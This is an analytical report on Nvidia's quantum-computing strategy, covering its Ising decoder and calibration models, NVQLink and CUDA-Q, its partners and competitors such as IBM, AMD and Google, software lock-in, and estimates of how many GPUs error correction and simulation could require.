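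In the same month, though, IBM and AMD launched a similar platform at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It pairs Nighthawk with AMD's GPUs and conventional processors. Rojas (2026), in *NVIDIA, IBM and Fermilab pair GPUs with quantum chips for error fixes*, takes this as a sign that IBM is working with several suppliers. IBM, then, can change the GPU in its design while keeping its own quantum processor.

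The argument for a neutral supplier rests largely on cost. Designing a new GPU or a fast network is extremely expensive. Nvidia can spread the expense over its much larger AI business, which most quantum companies don't have. According to Prior, Rigetti had revenue of $1.4 million in the third quarter of 2026, and D-Wave had bookings of $1.9 million in the same quarter. Neither could plausibly develop its own data-centre processors. Companies like these need Nvidia most, but they can also afford to buy the least from it. IonQ, which expects revenue of at least $505 million this year, has more choice, and IBM and Google have more still.

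### Who has the noise data?

A decoder works better when it accounts for the errors of a particular chip, and a company that runs its own chips can collect data on those errors every day. Google used such data to train the original AlphaQubit, while Nvidia trained its Ising decoders only on simulated data.

Nvidia lets customers train decoders for their own chips with the framework it released alongside Ising. This protects the customers' secrets, but Nvidia can't learn from the results or add any improvements to the next public version of Ising unless customers share them. Google, by contrast, can use every run on its own chips to help train its next decoder.

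A neutral supplier can draw on more varied data than a company that builds its own processor. Google's data come mainly from superconducting qubits, but the partners that contributed to Ising Calibration make several types of qubit, and some of them would presumably have refused to help a competitor. Some evidence suggests that this variety is useful. Stanwyck told Laser Focus World that a photonic company used an Ising model that hadn't been trained on the company's data and cut the engineering time for calibration to about a third, with no change in the quantum computer's performance. He didn't name the company or say how it measured the time, so the example is only suggestive.

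Companies that build their own quantum processors have the better case that their noise data gives them an advantage in decoding, because the exact error rates of a chip's gates are specific to that chip. Nvidia has a reasonable case in calibration, since the skills needed to interpret a failed Rabi experiment carry over from one laboratory to another. The IonQ machine in Boston could narrow the gap by giving Nvidia a processor to study on its own premises, though it will supply data on only one design.

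### Who controls the readout?

The path from the qubit to the decoder can also depend on other organizations' hardware. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, built its own open control system, QubiC, and connected it to a DGX Spark through NVQLink. The laboratory supplies the electronics that control the quantum processor, and Nvidia supplies the GPU and the link (Berkeley Lab, 2026). Futuriom's *NVIDIA Strengthens Its Quantum Connection* (2025) notes that Nvidia has to enlist partners for the quantum side of this connection.

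Those partners decide what data the decoder receives. A controller usually reduces each readout signal to a single bit, which discards information. A signal halfway between the usual values for 0 and 1 is less reliable than a clear one, and a decoder that receives the strength of the signal can give the doubtful reading less weight. AlphaQubit can use this extra information, but Ising's surface-code decoders can't, because they take only detection events.

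The link is fast enough to carry more data. A distance-13 patch has 168 checks, and sending one byte for each would take about 13 nanoseconds on a 100-gigabit cable. It is harder to get the controller maker to provide the signals in a form the decoder can use, and to keep that form stable as the maker's hardware changes. Google can settle this between two of its own teams, but Nvidia has to reach an agreement with each controller maker separately or persuade them all to adopt the same format.

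Some partners are moving in the other direction. In March 2025, SEEQC and Nvidia demonstrated a digital link that, according to Choucair, needs a thousandth of the usual bandwidth because SEEQC's circuits process the signals digitally before they reach the GPU. Nvidia has sketched a future machine in which Groq chips classify the readout signals, a job that controllers do today. If Nvidia and a controller maker both want to do this step, the controller maker has the stronger position because the signals reach its equipment first.

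Putting the decoder inside the controller also saves time by avoiding the trip over NVQLink, but this matters only on fast quantum hardware. This is awkward for Nvidia because on slow machines, where the link adds almost no delay, an ordinary processor may also be fast enough. Nvidia is trying to compete on fast machines with the Groq decoders.

### Waiting for other companies

Nvidia's plans depend on other companies' progress on quantum hardware, which it can support but not control. That progress is uncertain. IonQ, for example, unveiled a 256-qubit processor, Superion 256, on 8 September 2026 and plans to deliver it to customers in 2027. According to eWeek's *IonQ Superion 256 Brings 256-Qubit Quantum Hardware to the Data Center*, IonQ has made the chips and trapped ions in prototype systems, but it hasn't published error rates, workload results, or power and cooling figures for the complete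 machine. If a processor like this arrives late or performs badly, Nvidia can offer better software and faster GPUs, but it can't redesign the processor's ion trap.

The delay would hurt Nvidia less than its partners. Its main business is AI, and Huang has said he is used to waiting 20 years. A start-up that depends on one delivery has much less time. Prior calculates that Rigetti needed about $9.3 million in the last quarter of 2026 to meet analysts' forecasts for the year, and that $8.4 million of that depended on installing one computer in India before 31 December. Several such companies could fail before the technology becomes useful. Nvidia would lose customers, but the survivors would still need conventional computers.

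### Partners with their own decoders

Nvidia could also lose business if quantum hardware makers succeed, because a company that grows large enough can design the parts it now gets from Nvidia, as Tesla did. PsiQuantum's PRISM already runs on AMD's FPGAs, even though Nvidia has invested in PsiQuantum, and so does IBM's Relay. The decoder in IonQ's simulations needed only a conventional processor.

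IonQ plans to go further with a later processor, Superion 10K. According to Quantum Computing Report, control circuits on the same base as the qubits will route them, carry out instructions and run the schedules for error correction. The design could still use a GPU to decode the error checks, which is a separate job from scheduling them, but it moves work into IonQ's chip that a separate controller would otherwise do. IonQ aims to reach fault tolerance with Superion 10K in the laboratory in 2027, the year its machine is due in Boston.

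These companies could still work with Nvidia. *Nvidia's new quantum layer cut Fermilab's design work* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that IonQ already uses CUDA-Q Logical, and a company with its own decoder can still use GPUs for simulation, calibration and applications. But Nvidia would lose decoding, the one job that has to run continuously on every error-corrected machine.

Nvidia could respond by buying a hardware maker, the option Bishwas describes. It could easily have afforded one in April 2026, when Quartz put the combined value of the sector's biggest companies at about $31 billion. Waiting for a clear winner would raise the price. Regulators might also object. Nvidia abandoned its purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022 after competition authorities worried that it would control technology its rivals relied on. Buying one hardware maker would also turn all the others from partners into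 competitors. A purchase would therefore make the most sense if one type of qubit had won so clearly that Nvidia no longer needed the other makers.

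## Can open models and software make Nvidia's platform the standard?

While several types of qubit compete, Nvidia benefits if all their makers build on its software, so it gives most of that software away. It also gave away CUDA, the programming system that helped make its GPUs the standard for AI. CUDA programs run only on Nvidia's chips, which made users slow to leave Nvidia. Quantum programs written in CUDA-Q can run on many companies' quantum processors, so CUDA-Q could become common without tying users to Nvidia in the same way.

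### How CUDA kept its users

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007. Before that, scientists who wanted to calculate on a GPU usually had to express the problem as graphics operations. CUDA let them write C with a few additions, and it worked on graphics cards that millions of people already owned for games. Nvidia gave CUDA away and made its money selling chips.

Students learned CUDA on gaming computers and took the skill into their jobs. Nvidia wrote libraries for common tasks, such as multiplying matrices, and tuned them for each new chip. Researchers built programs on those libraries, and other researchers built on those programs. AMD launched a comparable system, ROCm, in 2016. By then a laboratory that wanted to switch had to translate its code, replace any library without an equivalent, tune everything again for speed and check that the results still agreed. Every year of new CUDA code added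 to that work. Nvidia's licence also makes switching harder by forbidding users to reverse-engineer compiled CUDA programs to make them run on other chips.

The investment site 24/7 Wall St. expects CUDA-Q to repeat this pattern, with developers who start early finding it harder to leave each year, whichever type of qubit wins. Training has already begun at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose flagship supercomputer runs on AMD's GPUs. The lab held a CUDA-Q course in August 2024. According to *OLCF CUDA-Q Training* (Lietz, 2024), participants could work on a small training supercomputer, on machines with Nvidia's A10 GPUs or on their own laptops.

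### What a CUDA-Q program runs on

Nvidia introduced CUDA-Q in 2022 under the name QODA. A programmer marks some functions as quantum "kernels" and writes the rest of the program as usual. In the example from Nvidia's *Introducing QODA*, a kernel puts the first of 30 qubits in an equal superposition of 0 and 1. It then links the qubits in order, using a gate that flips each one if the qubit before it is 1. When the kernel measures the qubits, they are either all 0 or all 1. The compiler can prepare the kernel for a simulator or a quantum processor.

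Nvidia's chips matter most for the simulator. A full simulation of 30 qubits stores 2³⁰ complex numbers, or about 8.6 gigabytes at single precision. Each extra qubit doubles that, so 40 qubits need 8.8 terabytes. CUDA-Q's fast simulators use cuQuantum, a free library that needs an Nvidia GPU. Nvidia doesn't publish the library's full source code.

A quantum processor can run the same kernel without any Nvidia chip. For Quantinuum's machines, the compiler translates the kernel into Quantum Intermediate Representation (QIR), a format that Nvidia did not invent and that other companies' tools also use, and Quantinuum's software handles the remaining steps. Quantinuum warns on the *NVIDIA CUDA-Q* page of its user documentation that people who use this route have to write their own code to manage jobs and save them locally. They also can't set some compiler and noise-model options. Quantinuum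 has its own tools, including the programming language Guppy and the compiler TKET, which Quantinuum's *Accelerating Quantum Computing* promotes as part of one platform.

The comparison with CUDA doesn't hold here because Nvidia controlled both the CUDA compiler and the chip, whereas the company that owns the qubits controls the last steps of a CUDA-Q program. That company can decide how easy CUDA-Q is to use on its hardware. A common language also makes it easier for customers to switch between quantum processors, which makes them less dependent on the hardware makers but not necessarily more dependent on Nvidia.

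There is also much less quantum code to tie users to Nvidia. Early CUDA users could speed up useful calculations immediately, whereas today's quantum programs are mostly experiments that could be rewritten without much loss. Many kernels are short, and a coding agent could probably translate them. The conventional part of a hybrid program is often much longer. CUDA-Q works alongside existing CUDA code, so a chemistry group with years of such code could add a quantum kernel without starting again. Its old CUDA code, not the quantum kernel, would give the group a strong reason to stay with Nvidia. CUDA-Q also works with OpenMP and OpenACC, two programming standards that other chip makers support.

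### What is open, and which chips it needs

The code repository *CUDA Quantum* lists CUDA-Q's licence as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone, including Nvidia's competitors, copy, change and sell the software. AMD could add its own fast simulator, but the licence does not cover the cuQuantum library, so AMD would have to supply its own equivalent. CUDA-Q can also simulate small circuits on a conventional processor, without a GPU.

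Nvidia has published Ising's weights, decoder training framework, calibration examples and benchmark data. It called the models "open source" in its April press release but named no licence there. Some open-weight licences restrict commercial use, so a company that wants to sell a controller containing a modified Ising decoder needs to check that decoder's terms. For the calibration models, the terms of the underlying Qwen or Gemma model may matter too. Nvidia also packages Ising as NIM microservices, ready-made software for running models on its GPUs, and has generally charged businesses to use NIM in production.

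Ising Calibration should be fairly easy to move to other companies' chips. Common open-source tools run Qwen and Gemma models on AMD's GPUs, and fine-tuning doesn't change that. Version 1.5 takes up about 62 gigabytes uncompressed, well within the 288 gigabytes of memory on AMD's MI355X GPU. The compressed version is more closely tied to Nvidia because it uses NVFP4, a four-bit number format that Nvidia's recent GPUs process directly. Users of other chips could compress the original weights in a different format, but they would have to retest the model's accuracy.

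Moving Ising Decoding would take more work. Its models are ordinary convolutional networks, trained with PyTorch, an open-source AI library that also supports AMD's GPUs. But Nvidia generates the simulated errors for training with cuStabilizer, part of its cuQuantum software. A team without Nvidia GPUs could use another simulator, such as Google's open-source Stim, and rebuild part of the training pipeline around it. Training takes billions of examples, so a slower simulator could seriously delay it. The team would also have to tune the network for its own chip, because Nvidia's published speeds come from an Nvidia data-centre GPU.

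NVQLink is open mainly at the quantum end. NVIDIA (2025) calls it "open and universal", and a controller maker can add the free circuit design to its FPGAs whatever type of qubit it controls. At the GPU end, Nvidia specifies its own computers in the announcement. A competitor could probably build a receiver, since the packets travel over standard Ethernet, but it would have to write software to put the data into its GPU's memory and start the decoder within microseconds, as Nvidia's software does.

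### CUDA-Q Logical and Fermilab's three weeks

Designers of an error-corrected machine have to choose an algorithm, an error-correcting code and hardware together, because each choice affects the others. For example, if the hardware has to move qubits to make the connections a dense code needs between distant qubits, the program takes longer. The extra rounds of error correction may require a larger code distance, which uses up some of the qubits the dense code saved.

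CUDA-Q Logical, which Nvidia added to CUDA-Q in September 2026, lets researchers simulate such combinations before anyone builds the machine. They can compare algorithms, error-correction methods and processor designs side by side (Wheatley, 2026, *Nvidia expands CUDA-Q platform to support fault-tolerant quantum processors*) and get estimates of the resources each design needs (Mitra, 2026, *NVIDIA expands CUDA-Q platform with CUDA-Q Logical*).

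One such estimate, from the Australian start-up Iceberg Quantum working with Diraq, is that 150,000 physical qubits could provide 1,000 logical ones, or 150 for each. Nvidia describes this as about ten times fewer than previous estimates, but Stanciuc points out that Nvidia doesn't say whose estimates it means, and that none of these logical qubits exist. Infleqtion, which makes neutral-atom machines, has paired CUDA-Q Logical with its own library of dense codes. *Infleqtion qLDPC NVIDIA CUDA-Q Logical* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that this work has not yet run on hardware either.

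Nvidia's main evidence that the tool saves time comes from Fermilab. Anna Grassellino, the laboratory's chief technology officer, said a team had explored combinations of algorithms, codes and hardware in three weeks, work that would normally have taken about five months. TMTPost's *英伟达扩展CUDA-Q平台，推出量子容错计算编排层* reports this as a sevenfold gain in developing fault-tolerant algorithms. Stanciuc describes the gain more narrowly, in line with Grassellino's account. The figure covers researchers' time on a design study and doesn't show that an algorithm runs faster or that a quantum computer will arrive sooner.

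The five months is also an estimate of how long the study would usually take, since no second team did it without CUDA-Q Logical. The time saved depends on what Fermilab would have used instead, and free tools for this work already exist. *Achieving Utility-Scale Applications through Full Stack Co-Design (2025)* combined three of them, pyLIQTR, Bench-Q and PyZX, to study one hardware system and found that improving every layer together could greatly shorten its estimated running time. A team that has already connected such tools would probably gain less from CUDA-Q Logical than one starting from nothing.

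Existing tools leave room for improvement. *Advanced Resource Estimation through Lattice Surgery Compilation and Logical Error Modeling* criticises open-source estimators for not compiling the program and for applying one error formula to every kind of logical operation. But Nvidia isn't the only company trying to do better. 1QBit, a Canadian software company, offers TopQAD, a tool for designing fault-tolerant machines. A talk in a tutorial by 1QBit (2025) was titled "Resource estimators of today, operating systems of tomorrow", so Nvidia also has competition for the operating-system label.

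CUDA-Q also now includes QUOPS, a benchmark from Sandia National Laboratories for comparing different hardware's progress towards useful machines. If governments or customers start asking for QUOPS results, hardware makers will have another reason to support CUDA-Q, even if they prefer their own tools for everything else.

### Named partners and actual users

When Nvidia launched Ising, it listed 12 organisations under each type of model. It said that Ising Calibration was "already in use" and that Ising Decoding was "being deployed".

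| | Ising Calibration | Ising Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum hardware companies | Atom Computing, EeroQ, Infleqtion, IonQ, IQM | Infleqtion, IQM, SEEQC |
| Other companies | Conductor Quantum, Q-CTRL | EdenCode, Quantum Elements |
| Universities and laboratories | Academia Sinica, Berkeley Lab's Advanced Quantum Testbed, Fermilab, Harvard, UK National Physical Laboratory | Cornell, Sandia, UC San Diego, UC Santa Barbara, University of Chicago, University of Southern California, Yonsei |

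The two lists contain 22 different organisations, 12 of them universities or research laboratories. IBM, Google and Quantinuum appear on neither list, although Quantinuum has run the most complete test of NVQLink, using a different decoder.

Being on Nvidia's list doesn't show how much an organisation uses Ising. Nvidia counted Q-CTRL among those already using the calibration model, but Q-CTRL's own post that month described parts of the integration as planned. UC San Diego has gone further and published test results, but they cover a decoder on its own, not one in a running quantum computer. IQM and Aegiq have built the calibration model into their systems, which brings them closer to depending on it.

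A quantum computer would depend on Nvidia if it stopped or worked noticeably worse without Nvidia's product. Ising Calibration is unlikely to create much dependence, because Nvidia's example agent can use other models. Nvidia itself switched the model underlying Ising Calibration from Qwen to Gemma after three months. A laboratory that replaced Ising Calibration with another model would mainly have to repeat its tests.

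For CUDA-Q, the claims are larger and vaguer. In 2024, NVIDIA said that most companies deploying quantum processors used it. "Used" can mean very different things:

- Quantum Art, which builds trapped-ion machines, connected CUDA-Q to its own compiler. In The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Art to Advance Scalable Quantum Computing Through Logical Qubit Compiler* (2025), the company describes its target as programs with about 200 logical qubits.
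- Quantum Circuits made its Seeker processor, whose qubits can detect some of their own errors, available to CUDA-Q programs, according to The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Circuits Integrates Seeker QPU With NVIDIA CUDA-Q for Hybrid Quantum-AI Computing* (2025).
- Infleqtion simulated a materials-science experiment in CUDA-Q and then ran it on its Sqale processor.
- PsiQuantum added CUDA-Q's simulators to Construct, its software for designing quantum applications.

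The announcements from Quantum Art and Quantum Circuits show that two products connect, but not how many customers use the connection. Infleqtion's work is better evidence. The team encoded two logical qubits in four physical ones, using a code that detects errors but can't correct them. NVIDIA reports that the logical error rates were lower than the physical ones across a range of inputs. Infleqtion has also published the program as a worked example, Superstaq's *AIM*. Superstaq, Infleqtion's own compiler, translated the CUDA-Q program into operations that the company's Sqale processor could perform. CUDA-Q helped Infleqtion write and test the experiment, but Infleqtion kept control of how its processor ran it.

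PsiQuantum's software, Construct, is the closest of the four to everyday use. PsiQuantum says that people in industry and academia already use it, and that they need fast simulation to check applications long before a suitable quantum computer exists. But PsiQuantum launched Construct before adding CUDA-Q, so the product would presumably still work without Nvidia's simulators, though more slowly.

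Nvidia's partner lists overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate its reach. Five of the eight organisations that Stanciuc lists as users of CUDA-Q Logical had also appeared on the Ising lists: Fermilab, Sandia, Infleqtion, IonQ and IQM. But Infleqtion and IQM now each use or are deploying three Nvidia products, and organisations like these would probably be the first to find it expensive to leave Nvidia's platform.

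Supercomputing centres may be a more reliable base. In November 2025, Nvidia said that more than a dozen would adopt NVQLink. Many such centres already own large numbers of Nvidia GPUs and employ people who know how to program them, so Nvidia's quantum software is a small addition to their existing systems.

### IBM works with both Nvidia and AMD

Qiskit, IBM's programming toolkit, is the best-established alternative to CUDA-Q. IBM released it in 2017, five years before QODA, and like CUDA-Q it uses the Apache 2.0 licence. It is the usual way to program IBM's quantum computers, and connectors from other companies let Qiskit programs run on machines such as IonQ's and IQM's. In some ways Qiskit's development has been more like CUDA's than CUDA-Q's has, because students could learn it for free on real hardware made by the same company. Nvidia can still gain when people choose Qiskit, because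 its simulator can use cuQuantum on Nvidia's GPUs.

In November 2026, IBM announced two similar research platforms within eleven days. The table draws on IBM's announcements of the AMD platform (IBM, 2026) and the Nvidia platform.

| | With AMD and Oak Ridge | With Nvidia and Fermilab |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 November | 16 November |
| Status at announcement | launched | planned |
| Conventional computers | MI355X GPUs and EPYC processors | DGX B200 systems |
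| Quantum computers | IBM's, including Nighthawk | IBM's, including Nighthawk |
| Main research | error correction, decoders, software for coordinating the two kinds of computer | linked quantum processors, physics applications, error correction |

Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Oak Ridge teams up with IBM, AMD to launch quantum error correction* that the AMD rack belongs to Oak Ridge but stands beside IBM's quantum computers in Poughkeepsie, New York. Scott Crowder, an IBM vice president, told her that it "doesn't solve everything" but is an important first step in speeding up research. IBM calls Oak Ridge and AMD its "initial partners", so others may join.

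The US Department of Energy wants a machine with 100 logical qubits that can perform 100,000 hard operations by late 2028. IBM's experiments have reached 70 logical qubits and 438 such operations. The target for operations is about 230 times higher than IBM's result, so IBM has good reason to try more than one supplier. Researchers using the AMD platform will compare the qubits, time and conventional computing that each error-correction method needs. If IBM runs the same decoders on Nvidia's systems, it will learn how much speed it would gain or lose by switching.

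IBM may want several suppliers, as Rojas suggests, but it wanted Nvidia's hardware and software even after it had started working with AMD. IBM reports that work with Nvidia and the Japanese research institute RIKEN made certain scientific simulations 79 times more accurate than earlier ones. But AMD can offer much the same as Nvidia. In *AMD builds the classical foundation for quantum’s future*, Gibson (2026) presents AMD's role as combining quantum and conventional computing, which is also how Huang describes Nvidia's.

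The part of the IBM-Nvidia work most likely to become a standard is a shared project with Pasqal on the Slurm scheduler. It uses the Quantum Resource Management Interface, an open-source layer that any hardware maker can use and that belongs to neither IBM nor Nvidia alone. Slurm previously treated quantum processors as add-ons outside its normal system for sharing resources, but it can now manage time on them under the same policies as GPU time. Nvidia has some influence over Slurm because in December 2025 it bought SchedMD, which leads Slurm's development, but it promised to keep Slurm open source and vendor-neutral.

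Smaller companies offer alternatives for particular jobs. Riverlane, the British company whose researchers proposed the parallel decoding scheme described earlier, sells error-correction systems built on FPGAs. Q-CTRL sells calibration software, and Quantum Machines and Zurich Instruments sell controllers. Most of them also work with Nvidia, so a hardware maker can combine Nvidia's link with another company's calibration software, or use an independent decoder with CUDA-Q.

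### Does openness prevent lock-in?

Large partners such as PsiQuantum, Quantinuum and IonQ already use Nvidia's products alongside their own tools or other companies' chips. Mixing suppliers means each company has to maintain and test more software, so smaller companies may find a complete Nvidia system cheaper.

Nvidia argues that its customers don't need this protection because the platform is open. Timothy Costa, who now heads its quantum business, told SiliconANGLE that researchers need an open programming platform they can customise, and that CUDA-Q Logical works "regardless of qubit type and architecture". In the Ising press release, Nvidia promises developers "total control over their data and infrastructure".

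Open releases protect users against some risks. Nvidia can't take back the CUDA-Q code it has already published under the Apache licence, and if it lost interest, others could continue the project. A laboratory that runs Ising on its own computers can keep its measurements private and continue using the same weights.

But an open licence does not make different chips equally fast. PyTorch is open source and runs on AMD's GPUs, yet most large AI developers that use it have continued to buy mainly from Nvidia, partly because the libraries underneath PyTorch have worked best on Nvidia's chips. CUDA-Q could likewise keep users on Nvidia's chips for simulation, where it relies on cuQuantum. The same could happen in decoding if a hardware maker spends years tuning a decoder and controller to respond on time through NVQLink, because moving to AMD would mean repeating that work even if all the code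 were public. Switching still takes little work because few machines run error correction continuously, so now is the easiest time for hardware makers to preserve that option by testing their decoders on more than one company's chips.

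## What does quantum computing mean for GPU demand?

Nvidia gains little from keeping quantum hardware makers on its platform unless they or their customers buy its computers. The company doesn't report those sales separately. Its revenue in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. A summary of its stock-market filing, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), divides the total into $60.1 billion from "hyperscale" customers (the largest cloud companies), $47.5 billion from other AI clouds, industry and enterprises, and $8.2 billion from edge computing, with no separate figure for quantum computing.

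When Nvidia launched Ising, it quoted a forecast from the analyst firm Resonance, which expects the whole quantum computing market to pass $11 billion in 2030. Campus Technology notes that this depends heavily on progress in error correction and scaling. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in $11 billion in just over nine days at its current rate, and the company's total revenue grew by $19.6 billion between the second and third quarters.

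### How analysts read Nvidia's moves

Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, saw the Ising launch as a reason for companies to buy quantum and AI systems together. In the firm's *Nvidia launches open models for AI-based quantum computing* (2026), published on launch day, he pointed out that the new tools run on Nvidia's platform. He expects customers to use quantum computers both on their own premises and in the cloud, connected to AI systems and supercomputers. On this view, each quantum computer sold leads to some GPU sales, though Mueller didn't estimate how many.

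In October, 李丹 (2026) made a similar argument based on simulation in the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. As quantum systems become more complex, the memory and computing power needed to simulate them grow quickly, so Nvidia can sell GPUs, networks and software to the field without making a quantum processor.

A September article in 24/7 Wall St. comes closer to treating the strategy as protection. It says Nvidia is positioning CUDA-Q as the layer that future quantum programs will run through, whichever quantum hardware succeeds. If computing shifted towards quantum processors, Nvidia would already have a place in it. But the article is a short, unsigned piece for investors, and its argument rests on the comparison with CUDA, a comparison that is weaker for quantum programs.

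Invezz (2026) was more sceptical on 16 April, two days after the launch. It argued that Nvidia had made the field more credible but had not turned it into a mature business, and that quantum shares had risen because of optimism, not a change in revenue or commercial readiness.

That rise was large but started from a low point. IonQ and D-Wave gained 50% in the launch week, and Quartz reports gains of more than 20% for Rigetti and Quantum Computing Inc. Even so, Rigetti was still about 15% below its January price and D-Wave about 20% below, so D-Wave must have lost nearly half its value earlier in the year.

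The companies' sales since then support Invezz's caution. Rigetti, for example, had third-quarter revenue of only $1.4 million. The jump in quantum shares when Huang returned in November was part of a wider rise in technology shares. Share prices show how much attention Nvidia can bring to the quantum sector, but they are weak evidence of how many GPUs the sector will buy.

### Simulating a 104-qubit protocol on JUPITER

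GPUs have four main uses in quantum computing: simulation, training, calibration and decoding. Simulation already uses the most chips. On 19 October 2026, Nvidia and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany announced a simulation that used 8,192 of Nvidia's GH200 chips in JUPITER, Europe's largest supercomputer.

The simulation modelled the preparation of magic states, the special qubits that a quantum computer uses up when it performs T gates. The older method, distillation, combines many poor magic states into a few good ones and needs many qubits. Cultivation, the method in the JUPITER run, improves a single magic state inside a small patch of code and discards attempts that show signs of error. Nvidia says cultivation could cut the number of physical qubits by 90% (Rojas, 2026, *NVIDIA Simulates 104-Qubit Fault-Tolerant Quantum Processor on JUPITER Supercomputer*). 李丹 points out that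 the saving applies only to preparing magic states, not to the whole computer.

Most simulations of error correction, including those that trained Ising's decoders, use random flips and Clifford gates, which a conventional computer can simulate efficiently. The Jülich team included two kinds of error that don't fit this method. In a coherent phase error, a qubit's phase shifts by a similar amount each time, so the errors can build up instead of averaging out. In leakage, a qubit enters a state other than 0 or 1. To model these errors in detail, the simulator has to store the amplitudes, the complex numbers that describe the quantum state.

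According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA and Jülich Model Errors in a 104-Qubit Quantum Protocol* (2026), the largest run stored about 35.2 trillion amplitudes in 512 tebibytes of GPU memory. That is 2⁴⁵ amplitudes at 16 bytes each, the number needed to fully simulate 45 qubits at once. The 104 qubits include every data and auxiliary qubit used at any point in the protocol. Measuring qubits ended their superposition, so the simulator could reuse the memory. Storing all 104 at once would take 2¹⁰⁴ amplitudes, far more than any computer could store.

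The number of qubits is therefore a poor predictor of how many GPUs a simulation needs. JUPITER's earlier 50-qubit simulation used more than 16,000 GH200 chips, about twice as many, according to *JUPITER Supercomputer Simulates a 50-Qubit Quantum Computer* (2026), a summary by SSB, Turkey's defence industry agency. That run stored the full state of all 50 qubits in about 2 petabytes, or roughly two bytes per amplitude, but modelled an ideal machine without noise.

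Nvidia's researchers developed the October simulation on their own GB200 machines in Boston, starting with 4 GPUs and increasing to hundreds before moving to JUPITER. Nvidia says this cut weeks of simulation work to days. Huang said the results showed how quantum processors and GPU supercomputers can work together, although the run used no quantum processor.

Google tested cultivation on a real processor at about the same time, and Rosenfeld and Gidney (2026) announced in *Bringing the magic* on 15 October that the method works on Google's hardware. Rojas reports a 40-fold reduction in errors and a fidelity of 99.99%. The technique still needs development at larger scale, but the experiment shows that researchers can already use hardware to answer some of the questions they study with simulators.

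Simulation still has an advantage for chips that nobody has built. In a simulation, a designer can switch off leakage and see how much the result improves, which is hard to do on a real processor. Real hardware is better for larger circuits, because each extra qubit doubles the memory a full simulation needs. With the same method, the Jülich team would need 16,384 chips to hold one more qubit and more than 8 million to hold ten more. Laboratories will probably switch to approximations or real quantum processors well before they need that many chips.

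### How many GPUs does simulation sell?

Large simulations are occasional jobs on shared computers. In March 2026, researchers at Osaka University used up to 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs to simulate an algorithm that calculates the energy of molecules. Osaka University's *World’s largest quantum circuit simulation for quantum chemistry achieved on 1,024 GPUs* (2026) says the run exceeded the previous 40-qubit limit for such simulations. The team had a 48-hour slot on ABCI-Q, a Japanese supercomputer. Using every GPU for the whole slot would total about 49,000 GPU-hours, or about six GPUs running for a year.

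JUPITER is also used for many other kinds of work. The European Union's supercomputing programme paid for half of it, and the German government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each. Nvidia's sale of those GPUs did not depend on anyone using them to simulate a quantum computer. Quantum research can help a centre justify buying a larger machine, especially one like ABCI-Q that was built with such research in mind, but it is hard to say how many GPUs are bought because of it.

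Smaller simulations need far fewer chips, though GPUs can still speed them up usefully. The French company Alice & Bob makes "cat qubits", which suffer far more from one type of error than the other. It used a GPU to decode 100,000 simulated runs of an error-correcting code designed for these qubits. Quantum Computing Report says this took just under two hours on one Nvidia GH200 system, compared with 18 hours on a 16-core AMD desktop processor.

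### Training and calibration

Training Ising's decoders takes little hardware by the standards of modern AI. Chamberland and colleagues trained each of their first five surface-code networks on 8 GPUs. They used 32 for the network with 42.6 million parameters and 32 for the one that estimates a chip's noise. If each of the 22 organisations that Nvidia named at the Ising launch bought 32 GPUs to train its own decoder, they would need 704 in total, which would fit in ten of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. A laboratory doesn't have to train continuously, so it can also rent GPUs or use ones it already owns.

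Calibration could need more GPUs as machines grow. A machine with 1,000 logical qubits at distance 21 would have 881,000 physical qubits. Suppose a model read six plots for each physical qubit every day. The RiverONE team measured 13 seconds per plot for Ising on an A100, so this work would keep about 800 A100s busy. The team's own smaller model takes 0.8 seconds per plot, so about 50 consumer graphics cards would be enough.

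Both figures are probably far too high for routine use. Programs without a language model can make most of the regular adjustments, as the FPGA routine described earlier does. If only one plot in a hundred needed Ising's interpretation, the number of GPUs needed would fall from 800 to eight. Newer GPUs can also process many plots together.

### About one GPU per logical qubit

Real-time decoding is different because it has to run for as long as the quantum computer does. Nvidia doesn't say how many GPUs each logical qubit would need, but the April paper on Ising's surface-code decoders contains enough data for a rough estimate. The paper calculates how quickly several GPUs could process 1,000 rounds from one distance-21 patch in parallel, and gives 0.179 microseconds per round for the Fast model on 8 GPUs.

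Multiplying the two numbers gives the total GPU time each round requires, 8 × 0.179 = 1.43 microseconds. A superconducting chip produces about one round per microsecond, so keeping up with one logical qubit would take 1.43 GPUs on average. Batching reduces this to 2 × 0.423 = 0.85 GPUs. The last column below shows this calculation, which is not from the paper.

| Model | GPUs | Blocks per batch | Microseconds per round | GPUs per logical qubit |
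|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8 | 1 | 0.179 | 1.43 |
| Fast | 4 | 2 | 0.244 | 0.98 |
| Fast | 2 | 4 | 0.423 | 0.85 |
| Accurate | 8 | 1 | 0.231 | 1.85 |
| Accurate | 4 | 2 | 0.324 | 1.30 |
| Accurate | 2 | 4 | 0.551 | 1.10 |

With Fast, a machine with 1,000 logical qubits would therefore need about 850 to 1,430 GB300s, which are among Nvidia's most powerful GPUs. An older or cheaper GPU would take longer.

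The true number could be up to three times higher because of how the paper counts rounds. Each GPU decodes two blocks of 63 rounds, one after the other, so 8 GPUs process 1,008 rounds, just enough to cover the 1,000 rounds once. But the blocks have to overlap. If each one contributed only 21 new rounds, the machine would need 2,500 to 4,300 GPUs. The earlier estimate of 12 Ising pipelines for one distance-13 qubit was higher still because it also included the time for PyMatching and used the GPU less efficiently.

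The estimate covers only the neural network. At a physical error rate of 0.3%, PyMatching needs another 5.26 microseconds per round after Fast runs, so each logical qubit would also need at least five conventional decoders running in parallel. Those decoders run on ordinary processors, which Nvidia also sells but customers can buy elsewhere.

Machines with slower qubits would need far fewer GPUs. With one round per millisecond, as on a typical neutral-atom machine, a single GPU could run the Fast model for roughly 700 to 1,200 logical qubits, or a few hundred if the blocks overlap as described. A trapped-ion machine might not need a GPU if IonQ's simulations with one conventional processor are right.

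Denser codes would also change the calculation. Iceberg Quantum's design, which Stanciuc describes, uses 150,000 physical qubits to make 1,000 logical ones, about a sixth as many as the distance-21 surface code would need. Fewer physical qubits produce less syndrome data, but these codes are harder to decode, and Ising has no model for them.

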